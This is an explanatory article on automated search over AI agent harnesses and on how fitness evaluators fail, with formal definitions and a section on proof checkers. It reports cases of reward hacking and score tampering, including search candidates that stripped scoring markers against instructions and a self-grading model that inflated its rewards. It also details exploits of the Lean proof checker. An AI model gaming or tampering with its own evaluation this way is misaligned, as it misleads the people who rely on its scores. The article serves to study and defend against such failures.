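# Fitness evaluators as the weak point in automated search over AI agents

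## How an outer loop searches over agents, and where the score comes in

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The software gives the model a task, carries out the commands the model writes (such as opening a file or running a program), returns the results, and repeats until the model stops. The model is a large neural network that is expensive to train, while the software around it is ordinary code. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists prompts, tools, memory, routines for checking work, and control logic as the contents of that code. Researchers call it a harness. "Agent harness" is a clearer name, because "harness" can also mean the evaluation harness, which is the code and machines that run an agent and record how well it did.

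*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing the agent harness around a fixed model produced a sixfold performance gap on the same benchmark. Until recently, engineers looked for such gains by hand. They read the records of failed runs, guessed at the cause, changed a prompt or a tool, and tried again.

An outer loop automates this work. A language model, the proposer, writes a change to the agent harness, which yields a new candidate. The evaluation harness runs the candidate on a set of tasks, and an evaluator (also called the fitness function) turns its behaviour into a score. An acceptance rule then decides from the scores which candidates to keep, and the cycle starts again. Lee and colleagues write the aim as an optimisation problem, and *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), a later analysis of where the gains come from, uses the same form:

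$$H^* = \arg\max_H \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; \tau \sim (M, H)}\,[\, r(\tau, x)\,]$$

Here M is the fixed model, H is the agent harness, X is the distribution from which the tasks x are drawn, τ is the full record of what the agent did on a task, and r is the scoring function. The search looks for the H with the highest expected score. The formula omits anything the designers want from the agent that neither r nor the choice of tasks reflects.

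### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of this kind over coding agents. Unusually, each agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) edits its own code, since that is itself a coding job. The search begins with a single, deliberately plain agent, which is the first entry in an archive. It consists of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a 2024 Anthropic model, with a command line and an editor that can only show or overwrite whole files.

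A cycle starts with a random draw of a parent from the archive. The draw is weighted. If α is the share of tasks that an agent solves and n is the number of its working children, its weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a selection weight of 0.5, while a childless agent that solves a fifth gets about 0.05. Once the better agent has four children, its weight falls to 0.1, which keeps the search from focusing only on the current leader. Every agent without a perfect score can still be selected.

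Two models then share the work of editing the parent. OpenAI's o1 receives the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, the change the parent submitted, and the hidden tests for that task with their results. It proposes one improvement, phrased like a request to a software engineer. The parent then carries out the request on its own code to produce a child.

The evaluation harness first runs the child agent on ten coding tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. A child that passes gets fifty more. If it solves over 40% of the sixty and ranks among the two best in the archive, it gets another 140. This staging saves money. Zhang and colleagues estimate model fees at about $350 for sixty tasks and about $22,000 for a whole run of eighty cycles, which took two weeks.

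Finally, the program stores the child in the archive with its score, provided the child compiles and can still edit a codebase. It does this even when the child scores below its parent. The program uses the score later to weight the random choice of parents, and the researchers use it to pick the best agent. Accepting lower-scoring children seems to have helped. The best agent's line of ancestors includes two dips in performance, and a rule that kept only improvements would have ended that line at the first dip.

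### From 20% to 50% on SWE-bench

After eighty cycles, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a coding benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

SWE-bench consists of real GitHub issues. For each task, the agent gets a Python project and the text of an issue, such as a bug report, and has to change the code to resolve it. To determine whether the task is solved, the evaluation harness then runs tests that the agent could not access while it worked. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a subset from which human reviewers had removed unsolvable tasks.

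They also used only part of that subset. The top score is based on 200 tasks from three projects, and the list in the paper's appendix shows that 153 of them come from one project, the web framework Django. So "50% on SWE-bench" means 100 resolved issues out of 200. A hand-built agent using the same model scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. It was the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced by April 2025. Newer models have long made both scores unremarkable, but the rise is still interesting because the model stayed the same throughout.

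The changes look like sensible engineering. The editing tool can now show a range of lines and replace a string instead of a whole file. A new check rejects a submission that is empty or touches only test files, and the agent tries again, up to three tries in all. Later versions make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose among them. The self-editing and the archive both seem to matter. Gains tapered off early when the first agent made all the edits, and when the researchers dropped the archive and always built on the latest version, one bad edit held back later versions. The headline score comes from the tasks that guided the search (the search split), so it doesn't by itself show how well the agent would do on new tasks.

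### What the original Gödel machine demanded

The DGM is partly named after the Gödel machine, a much stricter idea. Schmidhuber's 2003 technical report, *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only once it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful. According to the retrospective *2006* (2007), the machine starts with a user-defined utility function, such as expected future reward, and axioms that describe its hardware, its software and whatever its builders know about the environment. A proof searcher then works through pairs of a proof and a program until it finds a proof that switching to the program will raise utility.

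A program that can rewrite everything can also rewrite the part that would have detected a mistake, so it makes sense to require proof that a change is beneficial before it takes effect. The proof must also show, as no experiment could, that the machine would not do better to keep searching for another rewrite. From this, Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal and not merely a local improvement.

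Nobody can supply such proofs for the agents people actually build. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a new tool. More tools ought to help a coding agent, but whether a particular one does depends on how the model was trained and on the setting. A testing tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof would need a theorem about how a huge neural network will use an unfamiliar tool in unfamiliar code, and no such theorem is in prospect. The DGM therefore makes the change first, then evaluates the child by running it on a benchmark.

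This is a reasonable trade, but it has drawbacks. A benchmark run covers only the tasks in it, whereas a proof covers every case that the axioms describe. A measured success rate also fluctuates, unlike a proof. If tasks are independent draws, the measured rate for an agent whose true rate is 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points on sixty tasks and 3.5 on two hundred. Finally, the DGM's designers want agents that are better at improving themselves, but they measure success at resolving coding issues. They state openly their assumption that the first follows from the second.

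The Gödel machine's guarantee is relative to the utility function its user wrote. If that function were wrong, the machine would optimise the wrong thing despite its proofs. Replacing proof with measurement keeps this source of error and adds new ones.

### What other searches may edit

Several other systems run the same kind of loop and differ mainly in what they allow to change. ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems) has a fixed "meta-agent" that writes the code of new agents but does not change its own. AFlow searches over workflows, which are arrangements of model calls that together carry out a task. Meta-Harness lets its proposer rewrite a whole agent harness, in practice a single Python file that covers prompts, retrieval, memory and orchestration. HyperAgents, an extension of the DGM, also allows changes to the procedure for deciding what to improve next (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues,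 2026, *Hyperagents*).

In the DGM, that procedure was the request to o1, which people had written with coding in mind. Its limits showed on a task outside coding, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, where the original DGM reached a median test score of 0.0. After the researchers rewrote the procedure by hand for this task, the DGM reached 0.590. HyperAgents, which could rewrite the procedure itself, reached 0.710, though the difference between 0.590 and 0.710 was not statistically significant.

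Two more systems differ from the DGM in how they use the scores. According to the overview in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Self-Improving Coding Agent picks the best scorer to do the next round of editing, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by the performance of all its descendants. The descendants' performance may well be a better guide to which agents are worth building on, but it is still measured by benchmark scores, so an error in the evaluator also affects the rating. Even HyperAgents, the most permissive of these systems, keeps the evaluation fixed, and its main experiments also fix how parents are chosen. Zhang and colleagues give stability and safety as the reasons.

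An agent search edits the agent's code and leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas training adjusts those weights, the billions of numbers inside the model. A person can read the code edits, but nobody can tell what a model has learned by reading its new weights. The DGM's archive keeps every edit, so a reviewer can trace a suspicious score back to the change that caused it. However, the frozen model limits how good the agent can get.

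Agent search also differs from systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), in which language models propose versions of a program and an evaluator scores each one. The program AlphaEvolve evolves is itself the answer to a stated problem, for example a faster algorithm. If the score measures everything the program is meant to achieve, the work is done when the score is high. An agent is meant to solve tasks that nobody has set yet, so its score on a sample of tasks is at best an estimate of how well it will do on others.

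### Where the score comes from

Four kinds of evaluator do most of the work in these searches:

- A proof checker is a program that verifies that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules, and accepts or rejects the whole.
- A numeric score is a quantity that a formula or a simulator computes from the result, such as the height at which a simulated robot holds its torso in one of the HyperAgents tasks.
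- Unit tests are short programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare what comes out with what should.
- An LLM judge is a language model that reads an output and grades it, which is useful where no simple program can tell good work from bad.

A benchmark is not a fifth kind. It is a collection of tasks, each with an evaluator of one of these kinds, plus a rule for combining the verdicts. The usual rule is an average. For n tasks with m runs each, Wang and colleagues score an agent harness h as

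$$\bar{R}(h) = \frac{1}{nm} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{m} R(y_{ij},\, g_i)$$

where y is the record of one run, g is the unit test for the task, and R is 1 if the run solves the task and 0 if not. The average makes candidates easy to rank, and it throws a lot away. Two agents that each solve 100 of 200 tasks get the same score even if they have no solved task in common. Nor does a low average always mean low ability. The first agent in the HyperAgents experiments scored 0.0 at predicting acceptances because its answers were in the wrong format, and Zhang and colleagues note that part of the early improvement lay in learning the format.

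The proposer usually gets more than the average score. In Meta-Harness, it can search through the code, scores and full execution records of all earlier candidates. On a text-classification task, Lee and colleagues found that the best candidate reached 56.7% accuracy when the proposer had the records and 41.3% when it had only code and scores. The proposer also gets instructions, in which designers can describe what they want. The DGM's request to o1, for instance, states that an improvement should not be specific to any one issue or repository.

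But the instructions affect only what the proposer writes, not how the score is calculated. Because 153 of the 200 tasks came from Django, a trick that worked only on Django would have raised a DGM agent's score considerably. That agent would then have been more likely to be chosen as a parent, just as an agent with a better editor would be. The published edits are general, so this does not seem to have happened. Designers also can't count on the proposer to follow instructions. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own account, reports a side experiment in which some candidates removed the markers that a scoring function relied on, against explicit instructions. The designers' intentions affect the search only through the score and the text given to the proposer.

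## Four ways a score can rise without the agent getting better

Suppose the first agent in a search scored 50% and the final candidate scored 70%. The candidate may well be better. The score may also have risen because the candidate had a lucky run, suits these tasks and few others, satisfies the evaluator without doing what the designers wanted, or interfered with the scoring. These four causes call for different fixes. Researchers can tell them apart by experiment, so it makes sense to define each one by the experiment that exposes it.

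### Definitions and checks

Selection luck is a high score due to chance. A search favours such scores because it keeps the highest of many noisy ones. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Rerunning the candidate on the same tasks with fresh randomness measures this luck as the average drop in score.

Overfitting occurs when an agent really does solve the tasks in the search split, but its success does not carry over to new tasks of the same kind. Rerunning the search split won't expose this because the agent solves those tasks consistently, so the agent has to be tested on new ones.

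Gaming means satisfying the evaluator as written without achieving what its designers meant it to measure. The standard example is a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. Designers can check for gaming by measuring the same goal in a different way, such as with an engineer's review or a second, independently written set of tests.

Tampering means raising the score by changing how results are produced, measured, recorded or selected, for example by overwriting the tests. Researchers can check for it by rescoring the agent's work with the original evaluator on a clean machine that the agent never touched. If the agent may have interfered while working on the task, it also has to redo the task there.

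Together, the four account for the whole gap between score and quality. Let S be the recorded score, S<sub>clean</sub> the score of the same work on a clean machine, and S<sub>rerun</sub> the average over many fresh, clean runs. Let Q<sub>search</sub> be what a perfect measure of the designers' intention would give on the same tasks, and Q what it would give on new ones. Q is the agent's true quality. Then

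$$S = Q + \underbrace{(S - S_{clean})}_{\text{tampering}} + \underbrace{(S_{clean} - S_{rerun})}_{\text{luck}} + \underbrace{(S_{rerun} - Q_{search})}_{\text{gaming}} + \underbrace{(Q_{search} - Q)}_{\text{overfitting}}$$

Any of these terms can be negative, since a good agent may have an unlucky run. The formula's main weakness is that nobody has a perfect measure. In practice, researchers use another imperfect measure as the second one and have to hope that its faults differ from those of the first.

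Researchers also tend to run the checks together. The usual test for overfitting applies the same evaluator to new tasks. An agent that has memorised the expected outputs of the search tasks will do badly on that test and look overfitted, even though it never really solved those tasks. But a trick that fools the evaluator on any task will also work on the new ones, so a good score on held-out tasks is no evidence against this kind of gaming.

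### Why choosing the maximum favours error

Write the score of candidate i as its true quality plus an error, S<sub>i</sub> = Q<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>i</sub>, and suppose that the evaluator is unbiased, so that each candidate's error averages zero. The search picks the candidate with the highest score; call it w, for winner. Let b be the candidate that is truly best. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[S_w] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[S_b] \;=\; Q_b \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[Q_w]$$

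The first step holds because the winner scores at least as high as b. The equality holds because b's score is right on average, and the last step holds because no candidate is better than b. So the winner's score is, on average, at least as high as its quality. Unless b always gets the top score, an evaluator that is fair to every candidate will still overstate the winner's quality on average.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where managers choose the project with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed by the result. In the paper's example, reproduced in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero. If each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

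An agent search compares many more than three options. Take 50 candidates, each of which solves any given task half the time, and score each of them on 30 tasks. The standard deviation of a score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091$$

or 9.1 percentage points. The largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The winner should therefore appear to score about 70%, although it is no better than the other 49. With 300 tasks, the standard deviation falls to 2.9 points and the winner's expected score to about 56.5%. Ten times as many tasks cut the excess by a factor of only about three. On the other hand, the excess also grows slowly with the size of the search. Five hundred candidates on 30 tasks would raise the expected best only to about 77%.

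The normality assumption is harmless here. A score on 30 tasks can take only 31 values, but the exact binomial calculation also gives 70%. The independence assumption is less safe, because candidates in a real search share ancestors and often a server. An error that affects all of them equally doesn't help any one of them win, so shared errors make the excess smaller.

The example's assumption that every task is a coin toss matters more. If the agents solve half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average is still 50%, but the standard deviation drops to 5.5 points and the winner appears to score about 62%. In the extreme case, each agent always solves certain tasks and always fails the rest, so a rerun changes nothing. The candidates can still differ by chance in how well they suit the 30 tasks in the sample, and the search will pick the one that suits them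 best, which is overfitting under the definitions above even though nobody tuned anything.

Finally, the candidates in the example are all equally good, as in a search where nothing improves, and this is when luck has the most effect. In their 2007 correction to some of the paper's figures, Smith and Winkler confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. This is because a clearly better candidate tends to win on merit.

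Suppose that all eighty of the Darwin Gödel Machine's cycles had produced agents no better than the first, which solved 20% of its tasks. On 200 tasks, the best of them would have scored about 27% by luck. The best agent actually scored 50%, so luck alone cannot explain the rise, though the calculation does not rule out overfitting.

Errors of this kind also leave the ranking useful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation, measure equals goal plus error, and finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. The highest scorer is then still the best choice, though it is not as good as its score suggests. But if extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme values of the goal, the relation reverses at the top, and the highest scores go with lower quality. An average over pass-or-fail tasks has mild errors as long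 as the passes are genuine, but tampering can produce extreme ones. If one candidate in fifty has disabled the tests, it scores 100% whatever its quality and will win every time, even if more tasks are added.

### Eurisko and digital evolution

Researchers ran into gaming and tampering decades before language models. Eurisko was a program that discovered new concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb) in fields from number theory to chip design. Each heuristic had a "Worth" of up to 1000, which reflected how useful it had been. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that one of the first heuristics the program wrote, H59, quickly reached 999. He and his colleagues were excited, but at first could not see why it was so good. They eventually found that whenever a conjecture of high worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

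This was tampering with the record of credit. It was harder to fix than to diagnose, because Eurisko's heuristics had full access to its code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually moved a small part of the code to where the rest of the system could not modify it.

Eurisko also designed fleets for a tournament of the wargame Traveller, and won in 1981. The organisers changed the rules in ways that nullified most of the fleet's unusual features, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new design. Lenat wanted to win under the rules, so the strange fleets were not gaming, though they would have been if he had wanted a realistic navy.

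A larger set of cases comes from digital evolution, in which a program copies designs with random changes and a fitness function determines which ones reproduce. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field. In one, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, scoring them on their average speed over ten seconds. He got tall, rigid creatures that scored well by falling over. The fix was to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

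Another researcher, Krcah, wanted creatures that jump, and measured the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some of the winners were tall towers that never moved. He then measured the height reached by the block that started lowest, and the search produced creatures that had a long pole for a body and flipped upside down. A second measure exposes gaming of the first, but it can be gamed too once it becomes the target.

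GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, provides examples of both gaming and tampering. Researchers asked it to repair a program that sorted numbers incorrectly, and tested whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as being in order. This is gaming, since the tests ran as written. In other GenProg experiments, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One program deleted those files, which gave it and all the other programs perfect scores. This is tampering, though most of the programs that benefited had done nothing to cause it. Rescoring the programs with the target files intact would have exposed all the false scores.

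The case I would expect a held-out test to miss comes from an experiment on learning.

Simulated agents had to learn during their lives which objects were food and which were poison. The winning networks ignored the objects almost entirely. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by reversing its last response. New tasks from the same generator would have alternated too, so the networks would have passed them. The evaluation had to be changed to present the items in random order before it could distinguish learning from pattern-matching.

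The researchers chose these anecdotes for being surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often searches go wrong. The anecdotes do show that random changes and selection on the score can produce a candidate that exploits the evaluator without understanding it or intending to deceive anyone.

### Goodhart's law and the formal definitions

People often file such cases under Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular form, it holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it:

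- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus noise, so selection for the measure also selects for noise.
- Extremal: selection leads into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds, as when wind exceeds what a gauge can register.
- Causal: someone intervenes in the world and thereby breaks the link. A teacher who alters test scores is an example of what they call metric manipulation.
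- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the measure.

Selection luck is regressional, and H59's trick resembles metric manipulation. Beyond that, the two classifications don't match. Overfitting can be regressional, when a candidate happens to suit the sample, or extremal, when the search has pushed the agent towards designs that work only on that sample. Gaming can be extremal, causal or adversarial, depending on how it arose. The classifications differ because Manheim and Garrabrant sort failures by cause, while the four checks sort them by what would reveal them. Someone running a search usually sees the high score before learning its cause, and may never learn the cause.

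Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided". That is true of any inexact measure, but rerunning the agents reduces the part caused by random variation between runs, as far as the budget allows.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify manipulation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) classes a trained system's active manipulation of the measure as adversarial. In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, the adversarial category requires an agent with its own goals, which a GenProg program hardly seems to have. The essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and questions whether Goodhart's original law was about regressional effects at all.

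A stricter approach comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act so as to maximise a numerical reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward with a proxy, the reward that the system actually receives. The pair is hackable if there are two policies (ways of behaving), π and π′, such that

$$J_{proxy}(\pi) < J_{proxy}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{true}(\pi) > J_{true}(\pi')$$

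where J is the expected total reward. Their example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, since no choice of rooms that scores higher on it is truly worse. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen.

Very few proxies pass this test. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may mix actions at random in any proportion, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and trivial cases in which one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. More useful unhackable proxies exist for a finite set of policies, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) confirms in a corrected version of the theorem. An agent search scores only finitely many candidates, but designers don't know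 in advance which candidates it will produce, and the theorem doesn't identify a suitable proxy.

The definition also concerns what could go wrong rather than what did, and it excludes selection luck because it uses expected rewards. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead proposes that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has lower true reward than a base policy. Suppose a search raises the score by 30 points, of which 10 are real improvement and 20 come from gaming. If the first agent is the base, this is not reward hacking under this definition, because the agent improved. Anyone who relies on the score would still overestimate the improvement by 20 points. The smaller unit of gaming is therefore more useful for judging a reported score.

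Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define tampering as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, and exclude gaming. They separate tampering with the reward function, such as editing its source code, from tampering with the information it receives about the world. Skalse and colleagues instead treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They call the line between gaming and tampering "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering. If it didn't, that would be another flaw in the function.

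In principle, they are right, but the distinction is still useful in practice because the two problems need different remedies. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, argue that gaming calls for a better specified objective, while manipulation of the measurement calls for a design in which the agent cannot control its own reward. In their experiment, two small language models learned from grades that they gave themselves. On summarisation, one reached a reward of about 0.95 with an accuracy of about 0.05. When an external measure supplied the reward, accuracy was about 0.20. Rewording the grading instructions would not have removed the model's control over its grade. Supplying the reward externally did remove the incentive to inflate the grade, though some overconfidence remained.

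### Three hard cases

Suppose an agent harness has picked up a benchmark's file layout, and its prompt now includes where bugs of a certain type usually are. The gain holds up on a rerun and on new tasks from the same software projects, but disappears on other projects. Whether this is overfitting depends on what "tasks of the same kind" means. The gain is useful to a company that wants an agent for its own codebase, but it is overfitting if the goal is a general coding agent. Designers need to define the phrase before the search, because afterwards they could choose whichever definition suits the result. They could not have inferred a definition from the Darwin Gödel Machine's tasks, most of which came from Django.

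Next, suppose an agent retries until the visible tests pass. Each attempt is correct 30% of the time, correct attempts always pass, and 10% of incorrect attempts also pass. If attempts are independent and the visible tests also determine the score, the numbers are as follows.

| | Score | Truly solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 37% | 30% |
| Up to ten attempts | 99% | 80% |

Most of the rise is real, so retrying shouldn't be dismissed as cheating. But the gap between the score and the true success rate has grown from 7 points to 19. Each false pass happens by chance, but the gap is not selection luck, because the agent would score about 99% again on a rerun. A different measure, such as hidden tests, lowers the score to 80%. The 19 points are therefore gaming, even if every retry was an honest attempt to fix the bug. Comparisons should also account for computing use, since an agent with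 ten attempts may use far more than its rival with one.

The last case is an agent that stops logging its failures. If the evaluator computes the success rate from the agent's own log, this is tampering. An agent that solves 100 of 200 tasks and leaves out half its failures gets 100 out of 150, or 67%. A rerun would repeat the omission, but a clean evaluation harness that records every task it hands out would return the score to 50%. The score is just as wrong even if the proposer deleted the logging code only to save time. If the evaluator counts a missing entry as a failure, the same edit doesn't raise the score. If the score comes from separate tests and the log is only for people to read, the edit falls under none of the four definitions, since the score doesn't rise. But it leaves reviewers, and any proposer that learns from execution records, with less evidence about what went wrong.

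## Proof checkers: exact about the proof, silent about the statement

A proof checker is the hardest evaluator to fool in these searches. The best-known example is Lean, a programming language in which people also write mathematics. A theorem in Lean is a formal statement, and its proof is an expression called a proof term. Instead of writing proof terms directly, people and language models usually write short commands called tactics, such as one that simplifies an equation, and Lean turns these into a term. A small program called the kernel then checks every inference in the term against the rules of Lean's logic and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

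This arrangement suits automated search. The language model and the tactics can make any number of mistakes, because the kernel should reject a mistaken proof however the prover came up with it. Retrying is also harmless. In the earlier retry example, which allowed false passes, the score was 99% but the true success rate was 80%. If no incorrect attempt could pass, both would be 97%.

The kernel's acceptance of a proof guarantees only that the term proves the formal statement from the axioms used, given the definitions and theorems that the file imports. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the kernel performs only one of the steps between an informal problem and a reported score. Someone first has to translate the problem into Lean, and other software has to report the kernel's result. Both steps can introduce errors, and the kernel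 itself may contain bugs.

### Statements that miss the intended problem

A misformalisation is a formal statement that doesn't faithfully express the intended one. Some are slips. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found a missing pair of parentheses that made a problem in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics, impossible to prove. Others come from Lean's conventions, which can make a statement that looks right to a mathematician mean something else. For example, Lean gives every arithmetic operation a value, so 2/0 equals 0, and 2 − 3 equals 0 in the natural numbers. If a translator accidentally writes contradictory hypotheses, any conclusion follows from them and the theorem is trivial.

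Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems. They got 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample. The versions overlap, so these numbers are not an error rate. The defects made some scores too low and others too high. Two provers solved none of 20 statements with proven defects. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. On another benchmark, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the provers' pass rates.

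If a flaw in the statement makes a theorem unprovable, every candidate scores zero, so the task is wasted but the ranking doesn't change. If the flaw makes the theorem too easy, it favours whichever candidate finds it, which is a form of gaming that a perfect kernel would not prevent.

A well-known case is Problem 124 in the online collection of problems posed by Paul Erdős. In November 2025, Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of it. Within an hour of the news being posted in the Lean forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn and Buzzard, 2025), Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems first had to confirm the statement. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's later explanation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis. Nobody had noticed that, without it, the problem followed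 from a known result.

The formal statement came from a Google DeepMind repository described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026). The Lean translation mistakenly added a hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof never used it. The error that made the problem easy was in the published version, so a perfect translation would have had the same easy proof.

Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof can be exploited in another way. In Lean, the answer is a blank for the solver to fill in. The documentation for *Comparator*, a Lean checking tool described below, gives the example of a challenge to say whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. A solver can fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself and then prove that it is equivalent to itself. The proof is correct but useless, and the kernel has no rule against uninformative answers. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem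 Proving* (2026) does not count such outputs as solutions. Its remedy is to fix the answer in advance, or to exclude the problem if fixing the answer would remove the mathematical question.

The general remedy for misformalisation is to check a statement before using it as a test. *Formal Conjectures* requires review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Its 7,559 statements include 2,144 small tests, which are easy facts that should hold if the definitions are right. Provers also regularly try to prove and disprove the statements, and most of their successes turn out, on inspection, to reveal misformalisations. The project has fixed 291 misformalisations so far.

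Even so, an audit of 100 statements that the project had frozen for comparing provers found that 14 were unfaithful. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, four were unprovable, and three were too weak. The maintainers regard 14 as a lower bound. Language models can help with such audits but can't decide them conclusively. On 92 problems with known labels, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

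### Axioms, placeholders and misreported verdicts

Lean users can declare an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. They can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean treats the gap as an axiom. A valid proof may therefore rest on an assumption nobody has justified. The checks by Ammanamanchi and colleagues flagged 199 axioms or placeholders in the ProverBench benchmark. Any solver could have cited such an axiom as if it had been proved.

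The remedy is a command that lists every axiom a proof depends on, directly or through other theorems. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, only three standard axioms should appear. The list also shows whether a proof relies on compiled code for a calculation, which requires trusting Lean's whole compiler as well as its small kernel.

Searching the text of a proof for "sorry" does not catch every unproved step. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports a proof that compiled and passed such a search. It came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the smaller version of DeepSeek's model for writing Lean proofs. One step used a tactic meant for looking up lemmas. A bug in that version of Lean let the tactic close the goal without proving it or giving the usual warning. The hidden placeholder showed up in the proof's axiom list.

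The bug also affected published results. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found it in at least three proofs that DeepSeek had claimed, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the bug may explain why the 7-billion-parameter model beat the 671-billion-parameter one in some contexts, since only the smaller model may have learned to exploit it. If so, the learning took place in the model's weights rather than in an agent harness, but an outer loop that used the same verdict would also select for the exploit. Rescoring the proofs on a clean machine with the same version of Lean would have repeated the error, so this was gaming the evaluator rather than tampering with it. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

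Newer versions have had similar problems. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed a nonsensical proof next to the check marks that normally indicate success. The bug was in a function that splits text strings, outside the kernel's logic. Trail of Bits, a security company, found it while testing GPT-5.6 for code review.

Rechecking a proof outside the session that produced it closes many of these gaps. lean4checker runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches theorems that other code added without a check. SafeVerify is stricter and guards against a submission that changes the meaning of the statement, for example by redefining a symbol. However, it trusts any files that the submission imports, as Jason Rute notes in a forum discussion (Böving, Rute and Wieser, 2025).

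Comparator goes furthest. It takes the statement from a separate file written by someone trustworthy. It builds the submission in a sandbox, which limits what the submission's code can do, and exports the finished proof. It then checks, outside the sandbox, that the statement and all the definitions it depends on match the trusted file, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. It can also run a second checker, nanoda, which a different developer wrote in another programming language.

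The Lean Language Reference recommends this procedure only for high-risk uses, but it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs among the possibly malicious ones. An outer loop may score thousands of proofs that nobody reads, so it needs this level of checking. The procedure still relies on the sandbox, the comparison code and the trusted statement. It also assumes that the checkers don't all fail on the same proof, though two of them failed on the same one in 2026.

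### Bugs in the kernel

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. The proof worked because Lean's kernel dropped some parameters of certain nested data types without checking them. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the developers had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

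Comparator would not have stopped this proof, because the flaw was in the kernel it relies on. Nanoda did check the neglected spot, but a version only a week old had an unrelated bug that made it wrongly accept the kind of expression the proof placed there. Two separately written programs are unlikely to fail together on an ordinary proof, but they may well do so when someone, or a search, looks for a proof that passes both. De Moura still defends using independent checkers, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but he says users need current versions of both.

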